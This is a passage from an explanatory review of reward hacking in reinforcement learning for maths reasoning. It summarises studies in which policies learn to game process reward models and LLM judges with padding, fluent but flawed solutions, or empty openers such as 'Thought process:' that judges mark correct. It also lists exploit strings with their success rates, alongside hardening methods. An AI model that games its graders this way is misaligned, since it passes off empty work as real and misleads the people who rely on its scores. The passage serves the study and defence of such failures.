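The results for invented assumptions are also inconsistent. The main text describes two clusters of Qwen scores, one that fell by 1 and one that hardly moved. If every change were either −1 or 0, the average of −0.78 would mean the PRM missed about 22% of the assumptions. But an appendix caption lists invented assumptions as something the Qwen PRM misses.

The Skywork PRM's weak reaction may not be a mistake, because the PRM estimates the chance that a solution will reach the right answer. In the published example, the solution assumes without justification that two numbers are both greater than 20. If the calculation never uses that assumption, the chance of reaching the right answer stays the same.

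In a summary for general readers on the conference website, *Reward Under Attack* describes PRMs as "more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". The test with changed numbers is evidence against taking this literally, because the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average even though the solution stayed exactly as fluent. Xu and colleagues had also found that altered numbers strongly affected a smaller Skywork PRM. The scores from these PRMs do depend on whether a solution agrees with its question, but not reliably.

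### Text optimised to raise the score

The researchers next used access to the PRMs' parameters to search for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised the sequences on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and tested them on eight solutions to 2025 problems. These are the results for sequences of 100 tokens:

| PRM | 2024 solutions, before and after | 2025 solutions, before and after |
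|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The small Skywork PRM gave flawed solutions nearly the maximum score, including solutions the search had never used. The larger Skywork PRM's scores changed little, and the Qwen PRM's scores fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the use of the lowest step score.

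The placement of the tokens may also explain part of it. The researchers put them after the solution for the Skywork PRMs but between the question and the solution for the Qwen PRM. With a single token inserted there, chosen to raise the score, the Qwen PRM's score was still only 0.355, compared with 0.658 originally. The insertion itself seems to have lowered the scores, so the search had to make up that loss before it could raise them above the original.

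### Two training runs and two exploits

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, using PRM scores as the only reward. They ran the training with the small Skywork PRM and with the Qwen PRM, and tracked accuracy on the same problems without rewarding it.

| Reward from | PRM score | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning |
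| Qwen PRM, 7 billion | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% | One sentence with no content |

The policy's only step was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error to penalize, and because there are no other steps, its score is also the minimum step score. PURE's PRM-only runs improved accuracy before they failed and ended in similarly empty text. Some LLM judges also accept such openers.

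The same sentence would be a poor way to exploit the Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, because announcing a solution does not make a correct answer more likely. To raise the estimate, the policy had to write something that resembled a successful solution. The Skywork run also provides little evidence about credit for individual steps, because its reward was based on the last step's score and so worked much like an outcome reward.

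*Reward Under Attack* does not report the strength of any KL penalty in these runs. An ordinary penalty might not have helped much against the empty sentence. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. Suppose the empty sentence scores 1.0, an honest attempt scores 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. The formula multiplies the odds of the empty sentence relative to the honest attempt by $e^{0.7/0.04}$, or about 40 million. If the empty sentence started out 10 million times rarer than the honest attempt, it would end up four times as common.

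This is only a rough guide to GRPO, which rescales the rewards and usually stops before reaching the optimum. GRPO also cannot reinforce a sentence until the policy writes it, which probably happens early for a stock phrase like this one.

### How much of the gain was style?

The policy trained on the Skywork PRM still wrote full solutions, so its higher scores could reflect better reasoning. To test this, the researchers collected its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the gain came from phrasing rather than better reasoning, it should disappear after rewording.

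| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style and call the remaining 57% the content component.

Content that survives rewording may still be wrong, so the label is easy to misread. A policy can learn to attempt more steps, use more advanced methods or always state a final answer, and a careful paraphrase would preserve these changes. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of the 57% probably also comes from text that the PRM scores too highly. The 43% is therefore closer to a lower bound on the undeserved gain than to an estimate of it.

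The 43% depends on how well the rewording preserved the content, which is difficult when the argument is confused. If the rewording introduced mistakes or dropped details, some of the lost score was due to changes in content. If it tidied up the argument, the loss understates the effect of style. The researchers did not report scores for reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rewording changes PRM scores in general.

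The earlier editing test is a partial substitute. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02, about an eighth of the loss here. If the smaller PRM behaves similarly, training exposed a weakness to phrasing that the editing test missed. That test covered only text that no one had optimised for the score, yet the researchers concluded from it that PRMs have largely overcome style biases.

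The 43% applies only to the Skywork run. The paper's abstract combines it with "near-perfect" rewards, which fits the Qwen run better. The Skywork policy averaged 0.641 on the problems used for the rewording test.

### Was the policy too weak to learn?

The AIME problems were far too hard for this policy. A peak accuracy of 3 to 4% corresponds to about one problem in 30, so accuracy had little room to fall and was unlikely to rise with any reward. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 solutions contains no correct one 85% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from that group even with a perfect answer check. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on answer checks, so their Skywork run can't show that the PRM prevented learning.

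Scoring errors also influence training most on hard problems. The objection that the task was too hard applies less to the Qwen run, because its policy wrote the same sentence for every problem and had plainly stopped attempting solutions.

Experiments with other policies show that accuracy can improve before a policy exploits the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained the same three Qwen2.5 policies as PURE, two of them specialised in mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 4 points higher on three tests when trained with an unsupervised PRM than when trained with answer checks. With a supervised version of the same PRM, training collapsed after several hundred iterations for this model and after fewer than 50 for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The general 7-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting both PRMs. A more capable policy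 can therefore still exploit a weak PRM.

*PAPO* (2026) reports a run in which the policy first improved and then learned to exploit its process reward, which was based on a grading rubric. The policy had plenty of room to improve, and its accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Solutions then grew rapidly longer because longer answers earned higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

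Agrawal and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on easier problems. After GRPO training on the Qwen PRM, it solved 31.2% of GSM8K and 14.2% of MATH-500. When they repeated the training with a modified PRM, which passed 47% of the faulty steps in PRMBench instead of 69%, the policy solved 42.5% and 15.8%. So the PRM's errors affected what the policy learned, at least on GSM8K. But the paper doesn't give the policy's accuracy before training, so the results don't show whether training with either PRM made it better or worse.

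A policy can thus learn better reasoning from step scores until better-scoring text becomes easier to produce than better reasoning. In the AIME runs, better-scoring text was probably easier to produce from the start.

### Why resisting an attack does not make a PRM safe

The Qwen PRM resisted the optimised tokens better than either Skywork PRM, yet the policy trained on it collapsed within 100 steps. The token search could only add text to an existing flawed solution, while the policy could leave out the solution altogether.

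In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap by examining the training update. They estimated the value of each part of a solution by sampling continuations, then added this estimate as a step reward to the reward from an answer check. They measured how closely the part of the update that only step rewards can supply matched a direction that raises accuracy, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

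With a heavily weighted step reward, the agreement stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 throughout training, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy also moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as in runs with a low weight. The researchers consider this consistent with over-optimisation. Optimising a reward too strongly can reduce accuracy even when agreement is high at every checkpoint.

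### Searching for many kinds of failure

A search for the highest-scoring bad solution tends to return many versions of one trick. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) instead looked for varied failures in fixed PRMs. They sorted edits into a grid of five kinds and five strengths. The five kinds are adding an overconfident conclusion, adding checking steps, putting the result in formal language, changing the final number and repeating a wrong answer.

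The search, called MAP-Elites, starts from a correct solution and works as follows.

1. It tries one edit of each kind and stores the results in their cells.
2. It picks a stored edit at random and changes its kind or strength.
3. It applies the new edit to the original solution, and a program checks that the final answer is now wrong.
4. The PRM scores the edited solution. The search stores it if its cell is empty or if it raises the score more than the edit already there.

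An edit counts as an exploit if it turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises the PRM's score. The search evaluated 45 edits per solution for each way of combining the step scores. The table compares the Qwen PRM with a Llama-based PRM from the RLHFlow project.

| PRM and problems | Exploits, mean score | Exploits, minimum score | Largest gain, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 107 GSM8K solutions | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
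| Qwen, 82 MATH-500 solutions | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, 107 GSM8K solutions | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

The number of exploits is a poor guide to how much they raise scores. The RLHFlow PRM has by far the most exploits, but none raises its mean score by more than 0.005. The Qwen PRM's 44 exploits come from 18 of the 107 solutions, and only four solutions have one that raises the score by more than 0.1. On MATH-500, taking the minimum left 19 exploits but reduced the largest gain to 0.020.

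Padding was the main way to exploit the Qwen PRM's mean score. The typical exploit gave a wrong answer and followed it with fluent checking steps that scored above the solution's average. Shihab and Afrin then replaced the deceptive edits with simple ones. Adding meaningless filler or restatements of the goal produced 47 exploits, even though the added text didn't argue for the wrong answer. Changing intermediate numbers, dropping steps or swapping the numbers in a calculation produced none.

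Every Qwen exploit also raised the RLHFlow PRM's score, and 93% of the RLHFlow exploits raised the Qwen PRM's score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, but these two both appear vulnerable to padding, though its effect on the RLHFlow PRM is tiny.

### What the search cannot certify

On GSM8K, the search found almost nothing wrong with the Qwen PRM's minimum score. Tiwari and colleagues used the same score in training, and their policy ended up producing one empty sentence. They used different problems, but the search probably missed this exploit mainly because none of its 25 cells contains an edit that deletes the solution, so even filling every cell would not test for it.

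Shihab and Afrin also explain why covering most of the grid doesn't guarantee that the worst exploit in it is fixed. If developers repair a PRM against the exploits in 90% of the cells, the average exploit becomes weaker, but the worst one may be in the other 10%. They demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. After they repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining exploit was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. After they repaired all but one cell, it was 15% as severe.

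A guarantee about the worst case needs to show that every possible attack is similar to one that someone has tested. In their theorem, the largest remaining gain is at most

$$\varepsilon + L\,r,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain among the tested attacks after the repair, $r$ is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and $L$ is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. No one knows $r$ or $L$ for all the text that a policy could write. Shihab and Afrin calculated an example for their own grid but present it as a diagnostic, partly because a failed search does not prove that a cell is safe.

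A faulty test can also make a PRM look safe. When researchers tried to examine a Skywork PRM, their program misread its output and recorded zero for every change. They excluded the run instead of reporting that the PRM had no exploits.

MAP-Elites added little at this scale. With the same budget, trying all 25 cells found exploits in slightly more of them. The grid is useful because it shows which kinds of edit have been tried.

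The exploits were still useful for training a better PRM. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on exploits from half of the GSM8K problems, then searched the other half for new ones, using mean scores. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Training on exploits from a random or exhaustive search worked at least as well. The repaired PRM ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Shihab and Afrin tested the repair only against the kinds of edit in their grid and did not train a policy on the repaired PRM.

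## Why do LLM judges approve answers that contain no reasoning?

The policy trained on the Qwen PRM ended up writing only an opening sentence. Policies trained against LLM judges have done the same, even though the judges were given the correct answer. The judges in this section grade a whole response at once. They receive the question, the response and a reference answer, and reply "yes" or "no", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

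LLM judges' mistakes also matter for step scores, because a generative PRM is often the same kind of model with a different prompt. Comparing a response with a known answer should be easier than scoring a step, because an opening sentence may pass as an error-free step but can't match a reference answer.

### The run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across the problem during an ordinary training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model about ten times larger, as the judge. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, with four responses per question and a KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply.

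The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the rest were variations on the second sentence. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

### Which judges accept an empty answer?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether other judges had the same weakness by submitting ten strings as complete answers. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They prompted general-purpose judges to reply "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every "yes" was a false positive.

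The table shows the false positive rate in percent, averaged over the ten strings. Multi-subject and NaturalReasoning contain questions from many fields, and the other three test sets contain maths questions. The last three judges are specialised verifiers that used their own prompts.

| Judge | Date of model or version | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
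| Llama-3-70B | 2024 | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | January 2025 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
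| Omni-Judge | 2024 | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 |
| General-Verifier | 2025 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 2025 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Overall, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of the empty answers and o1 accepted 6%. A judge's highest acceptance rate is often more informative than its average, because a policy needs only one string that works. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions, and o1 accepted it on 37.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems. General-Verifier rejected most of the strings on AIME but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of problems.

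Judges make mistakes on ordinary answers as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which an LLM verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, and they conclude that model-based verifiers are biased towards accepting answers.

### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and high at 32 and 72 billion. But the 0.5-billion-parameter model is a poor judge. Its agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was only κ = 0.10, compared with 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A judge that rejected nearly everything would have both a low false positive rate and low agreement. The advice to use mid-sized judges is based on this one family of 2024 models, and the overall false positive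 rates of the two Llama judges differ by less than four points.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their solution with the reference answer, ignoring the response. They had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 doing this. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference answer. Separately, they asked judges to reason step by step before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts.

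| Judge | Test | Standard prompt | Reasoning and vote | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| | MATH | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| | AIME | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| | Multi-subject | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| | NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| | MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 |
| | AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| | Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
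| | NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 |

When the 72-billion-parameter judge was not shown the question, its errors on mathematics almost disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts. This validates the hypothesis only partially, as the researchers note, because on NaturalReasoning the judge still accepted half of the empty answers, even though it could not have solved questions it had not seen.

The results with step-by-step reasoning also support the self-solving explanation, although the paper doesn't discuss this. If a judge approves empty answers because it has solved the problem itself, it should approve more of them on easy problems. With step-by-step reasoning, both Qwen judges had their highest mathematical error rate on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, and their lowest on AIME, the hardest. So did Llama-3-8B (78% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH and 8% on AIME) and Llama-3-70B (97%, 83% and 57%).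 This pattern doesn't appear consistently with the standard prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. With that prompt, Llama-3-8B accepted 82% of the empty answers on AIME, where it could probably solve very few of the problems. Self-solving is therefore a plausible explanation for judges that reason before deciding, but some judges also accept empty answers for other reasons.

Reasoning and voting reduced errors in some cases, especially on general questions, but raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's error rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. The researchers always used the two together, so their separate effects are unknown. Voting alone can only make a judge's usual verdict more frequent. If a judge accepts a particular empty answer 90% of the time, taking the majority of five independent verdicts raises the acceptance rate to 99%.

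Removing the question is also less reliable than the table suggests. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a different prompt that also left out the question. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of 471 math problems, compared with 12% on MATH in the earlier test. The second prompt was worded differently and let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens, and either change could be responsible. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question only for mathematics, because on general questions a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

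### Training a judge on truncated answers

The same paper addresses this by training the judge on examples of empty answers. The researchers started from an existing set of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had graded. They selected 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. That sentence typically describes what the problem asks for. None of the truncated answers matched the ten test strings.

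The Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs, are two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on the combined 180,000 examples. An earlier model, Multi-sub RM, is a useful comparison because it has the same 7-billion-parameter base but was trained only on the original 160,000 examples.

| Judge | Average, all five tests | Average, NaturalReasoning | Highest rate for one string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
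| Multi-sub RM, 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B, 180,000 examples | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Master-RM-32B, 180,000 examples | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The larger Master-RM accepted 3.6% of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning, and 5.4% when the answer was the Spanish word for "solution". The paper describes the Master-RMs' false positive rates as near zero on every test, which is fair only for the smaller model.

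Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen model also came without the truncated answers. The average false positive rate fell from 12.6% to 1.1% with Multi-sub RM, which was trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, though it also used a different prompt, which may explain part of the drop. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors. This still matters because Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 10.9% of the time on NaturalReasoning.

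The extra negative examples did not make the smaller judge noticeably too strict. On 500 responses graded by people, its agreement with the human graders was κ = 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of difficult grading decisions, it was right 84.4% of the time, against 82.5%. But the paper does not report training a policy with a Master-RM as the reward, so these results cover only a fixed list of strings.

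### Replacing an answer and adding to it

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) used an automated search to find many more short strings that judges accept. It tested the strings both as the entire answer, as in the experiments above, and added to the end of a wrong answer. The table averages the results over four test sets and counts a question as a failure if any string in the collection gets the judge to accept the answer.

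| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (2024) | 86.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | 90.6 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 94.6 | 3.5 |
| Master-RM-7B (2025) | 5.8 | 0.0 |

These rates look worse than those in the earlier tables partly because of how failures are counted. A collection can contain hundreds of strings, and the median string worked on 30% of questions by itself. The two columns are also not perfectly comparable, because some judges were tested with a smaller collection in the second.

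Most judges did much better in the second test, probably because the prompt included a wrong answer that they could compare with the reference. Li and colleagues consider this test more realistic than the first, but its wrong answers were single sentences such as "Therefore," followed by a number, so it provides little evidence about how judges handle long, flawed solutions. The first test also reflects what can happen in training, as the collapsed run showed.

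False positive rates also depend on the test procedure. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted a blank space on 49.4% of MATH problems. Li and colleagues tried all ten of the earlier strings on the same judge, and it accepted at least one of them on only 0.01% of MATH problems. The two groups probably formatted the prompt or read the verdict differently. A published rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing a judge in the exact setup used for training.

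### Training against an ordinary and a hardened judge

Li and colleagues also trained policies without showing them any of the strings. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, as the judge. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses. They repeated the experiment with a hardened judge, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included ordinary wrong answers and the strings, either alone or inside plausible solutions. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong responses.

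| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average wrong responses approved | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Approved responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The ordinary judge's average on GSM8K depends heavily on a single run with 5,629 false positives, and its median was 86. The hardened judge's median was 17, so the improvement does not depend on that run. The correctness figures are approximate because the check looked for the reference answer anywhere in the response.

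Across the 20 runs with the ordinary judge, 88% of the wrong responses it approved were empty. The ordinary judge approved 11,594 empty responses, and the hardened judge approved 74. Empty responses were not among the strings the researchers had collected, so the hardened judge's training helped against an exploit it had not specifically targeted.

Some failures did not come from the judge's errors, however. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the average response still fell below 30 words near the end of training. One GSM8K run ended with empty responses, even though the hardened judge had approved only 68 wrong responses during the run. The count of "no collapses" covers only false positives, so it does not include this loss of useful output.

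One MATH run with the ordinary judge suggests how a policy can get stuck. The policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps but was producing empty responses by step 170. The judge approved only 200 of these, out of more than 5,000 if the policy kept producing them until step 500. A small share of approvals may be enough to start the change. Once every response to a question is the same and the judge scores them consistently, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

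A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited the ordinary judge less. Three runs on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse, and 85% of the responses the judge approved were correct. The stronger policy could get more of its reward by solving problems.

Training against General-Verifier went worse. All five runs collapsed, with about half of the responses counted as false positives, even though the collected strings had worked on fewer than 4% of questions in every test set. This judge writes an explanation before its verdict. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, the verifier supplied one in its explanation and then approved the solution. This resembles the self-solving that Zhao's group suspected, and a test with fixed strings had not detected it.

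### Judges from 2026 and the flaws policies find

Newer judges give mixed results in the available tests. Lyu and colleagues submitted 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer and left the question out of the prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model run with its extended reasoning mode off, accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone opening brace on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a 2026 proprietary judge.

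xVerify-0.5B-I, an older and much smaller judge that returns a label without an explanation, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative ones remained robust.

Whether a policy exploits a flaw depends on how often it writes the string as well as on how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

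$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, 256 in the experiments, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain only the pattern. In one run, the judge accepted a bare claim that a theorem proves the answer on 90% of problems, and a boast about an advanced algorithm on 61%. But the starting policy wrote the theorem claim in only 0.59% of attempts, compared with 2.13% for the boast. The expected number of rewards per step was therefore 1.4 for the theorem claim and 3.3 for the boast, and the policy exploited the boast.

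The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 36 main runs against seven judges, and the policy exploited a judge in 12 of them. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. A judge that graded 97.9% of ordinary responses correctly was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one that graded 93.3% correctly was exploited in one of three.

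An important limitation of these results is that the researchers added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data, because only 19 of its 174,760 responses had matched any of them. Policies without this addition did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The policies in the two earlier papers found exploits without it, so how soon a policy finds exploits probably depends on the policy and the questions.

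All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems that the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems it solved five to seven times. An accepted string earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. By this reasoning, Master-RM-32B's 5.4% error rate would be a danger mainly on problems that the policy solves less than 5.4% of the time.

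## Are judges that explain their verdict on each step harder to exploit?

PURE's PRM gave "Thank you." a high score partly because it scored text from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. A generative PRM can read the entire solution before it writes its verdicts, so it should detect when a solution is empty, repeats itself or lacks a conclusion. People can also inspect its reasons. The evidence only partly supports this expectation. Rahman and colleagues got better results from a judge that wrote reasons than from one that did not, but before they added strict format rules, policies learned to exploit both within about 100 training steps.

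### How a generative PRM checks a solution

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a generative PRM called ThinkPRM from open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. ThinkPRM goes through a solution in order and writes a boxed "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. In a published example, a solution includes the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. ThinkPRM writes out a doubt about the claim, works through the three faces lost and the three gained, and then accepts it. The numerical score comes from the probability that the model assigned to a positive verdict.

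Reasoning models are bad at judging steps and explaining their verdicts without further training. Changing a few words of the instructions moved their F1 score on ProcessBench by up to 3 or 4 points. Some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. One model's accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones reached 7,000 or 8,000.

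The researchers fixed most of this with 1,000 training examples, which cover about 8,000 step labels. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if it was reasonably short and its verdict matched the human label on every step. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM trained on these examples scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a discriminative PRM trained from the same base model on 712,000 labels. It was also 8 points better at selecting answers to physics questions, a lead of about seven questions on a test of only 86.

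The filter compares verdicts with human labels but does not examine the reasoning, so a check that reaches the right verdicts through bad arguments can become a training example. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some may have. They also noticed that once ThinkPRM marks a step as incorrect, it is more likely to reject later steps. They do not report whether positive verdicts have a similar effect, but if so, a run of easy opening steps could help a later mistake pass. Their main experiments use ThinkPRM for selection and search, and do not train the policy on its verdicts.

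### Labels from 16 checks of every solution

Rahman and colleagues did train policies on a generative PRM. They prepared its training data without human labels or known answers:

1. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution 16 times, giving a reason and a verdict for each step.
3. A majority vote among the 16 verdicts decided the label of each step.
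4. The researchers randomly picked one check whose verdicts agreed with the majority on every step and used it as the training example.

This gave the researchers about 63,000 examples. Single verdicts matched their own labels on 76% of steps, and the majority of 16 verdicts matched on 89%. If the verdicts had been independent, the majority would have been correct nearly 99% of the time, so the checks evidently share many of their mistakes, and the PRM learns those mistakes as if they were correct verdicts. Asking the checking model to criticise and revise a single check also helped, but less than voting did.

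The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first gives only a final yes-or-no verdict on the solution. The second gives a verdict on each step and then a final one, and the third also writes a reason before each step verdict. The reasons did not help on ProcessBench, where the third version scored 65.7 and the second scored 67.5.

### Four ways to turn verdicts into rewards

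Let $y$ be 1 if the final verdict is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the solution follows the format rules described below. The simplest reward, which Rahman and colleagues call process-aware, uses the step verdicts only indirectly:

$$r = f \cdot y$$

The PRM writes its final verdict after its step verdicts, so they can influence it. The step-augmented reward adds the share of steps that the PRM judged correct, with $k$ correct steps out of $n$:

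$$r = f \cdot \left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)$$

A method called selective advantage starts from the process-aware reward and converts it into an advantage $\hat{A}$ for the whole solution. It then applies that advantage only to the steps whose own verdicts agree with it:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} \ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct} \\ \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \text{ and the step is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

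In the faulty solution to the pencil problem, the two correct steps at the start would receive an advantage of zero, and only the wrong division and the wrong answer would receive a negative one. This avoids punishing correct steps, which happened when step scores were summed.

The global step reward gives each step $+1/n$ if it is correct and $-1/n$ if it is not. The algorithm normalises these values across every step in the group's solutions. Then, for each step, it adds up the normalised values from that step to the end of the solution. This sum makes up 20% of the advantage, and the process-aware verdict makes up the other 80%.

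The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions so that it would mark its steps and answer with tags a program could find. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, using a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001).

### Adding a problem that the policy can solve

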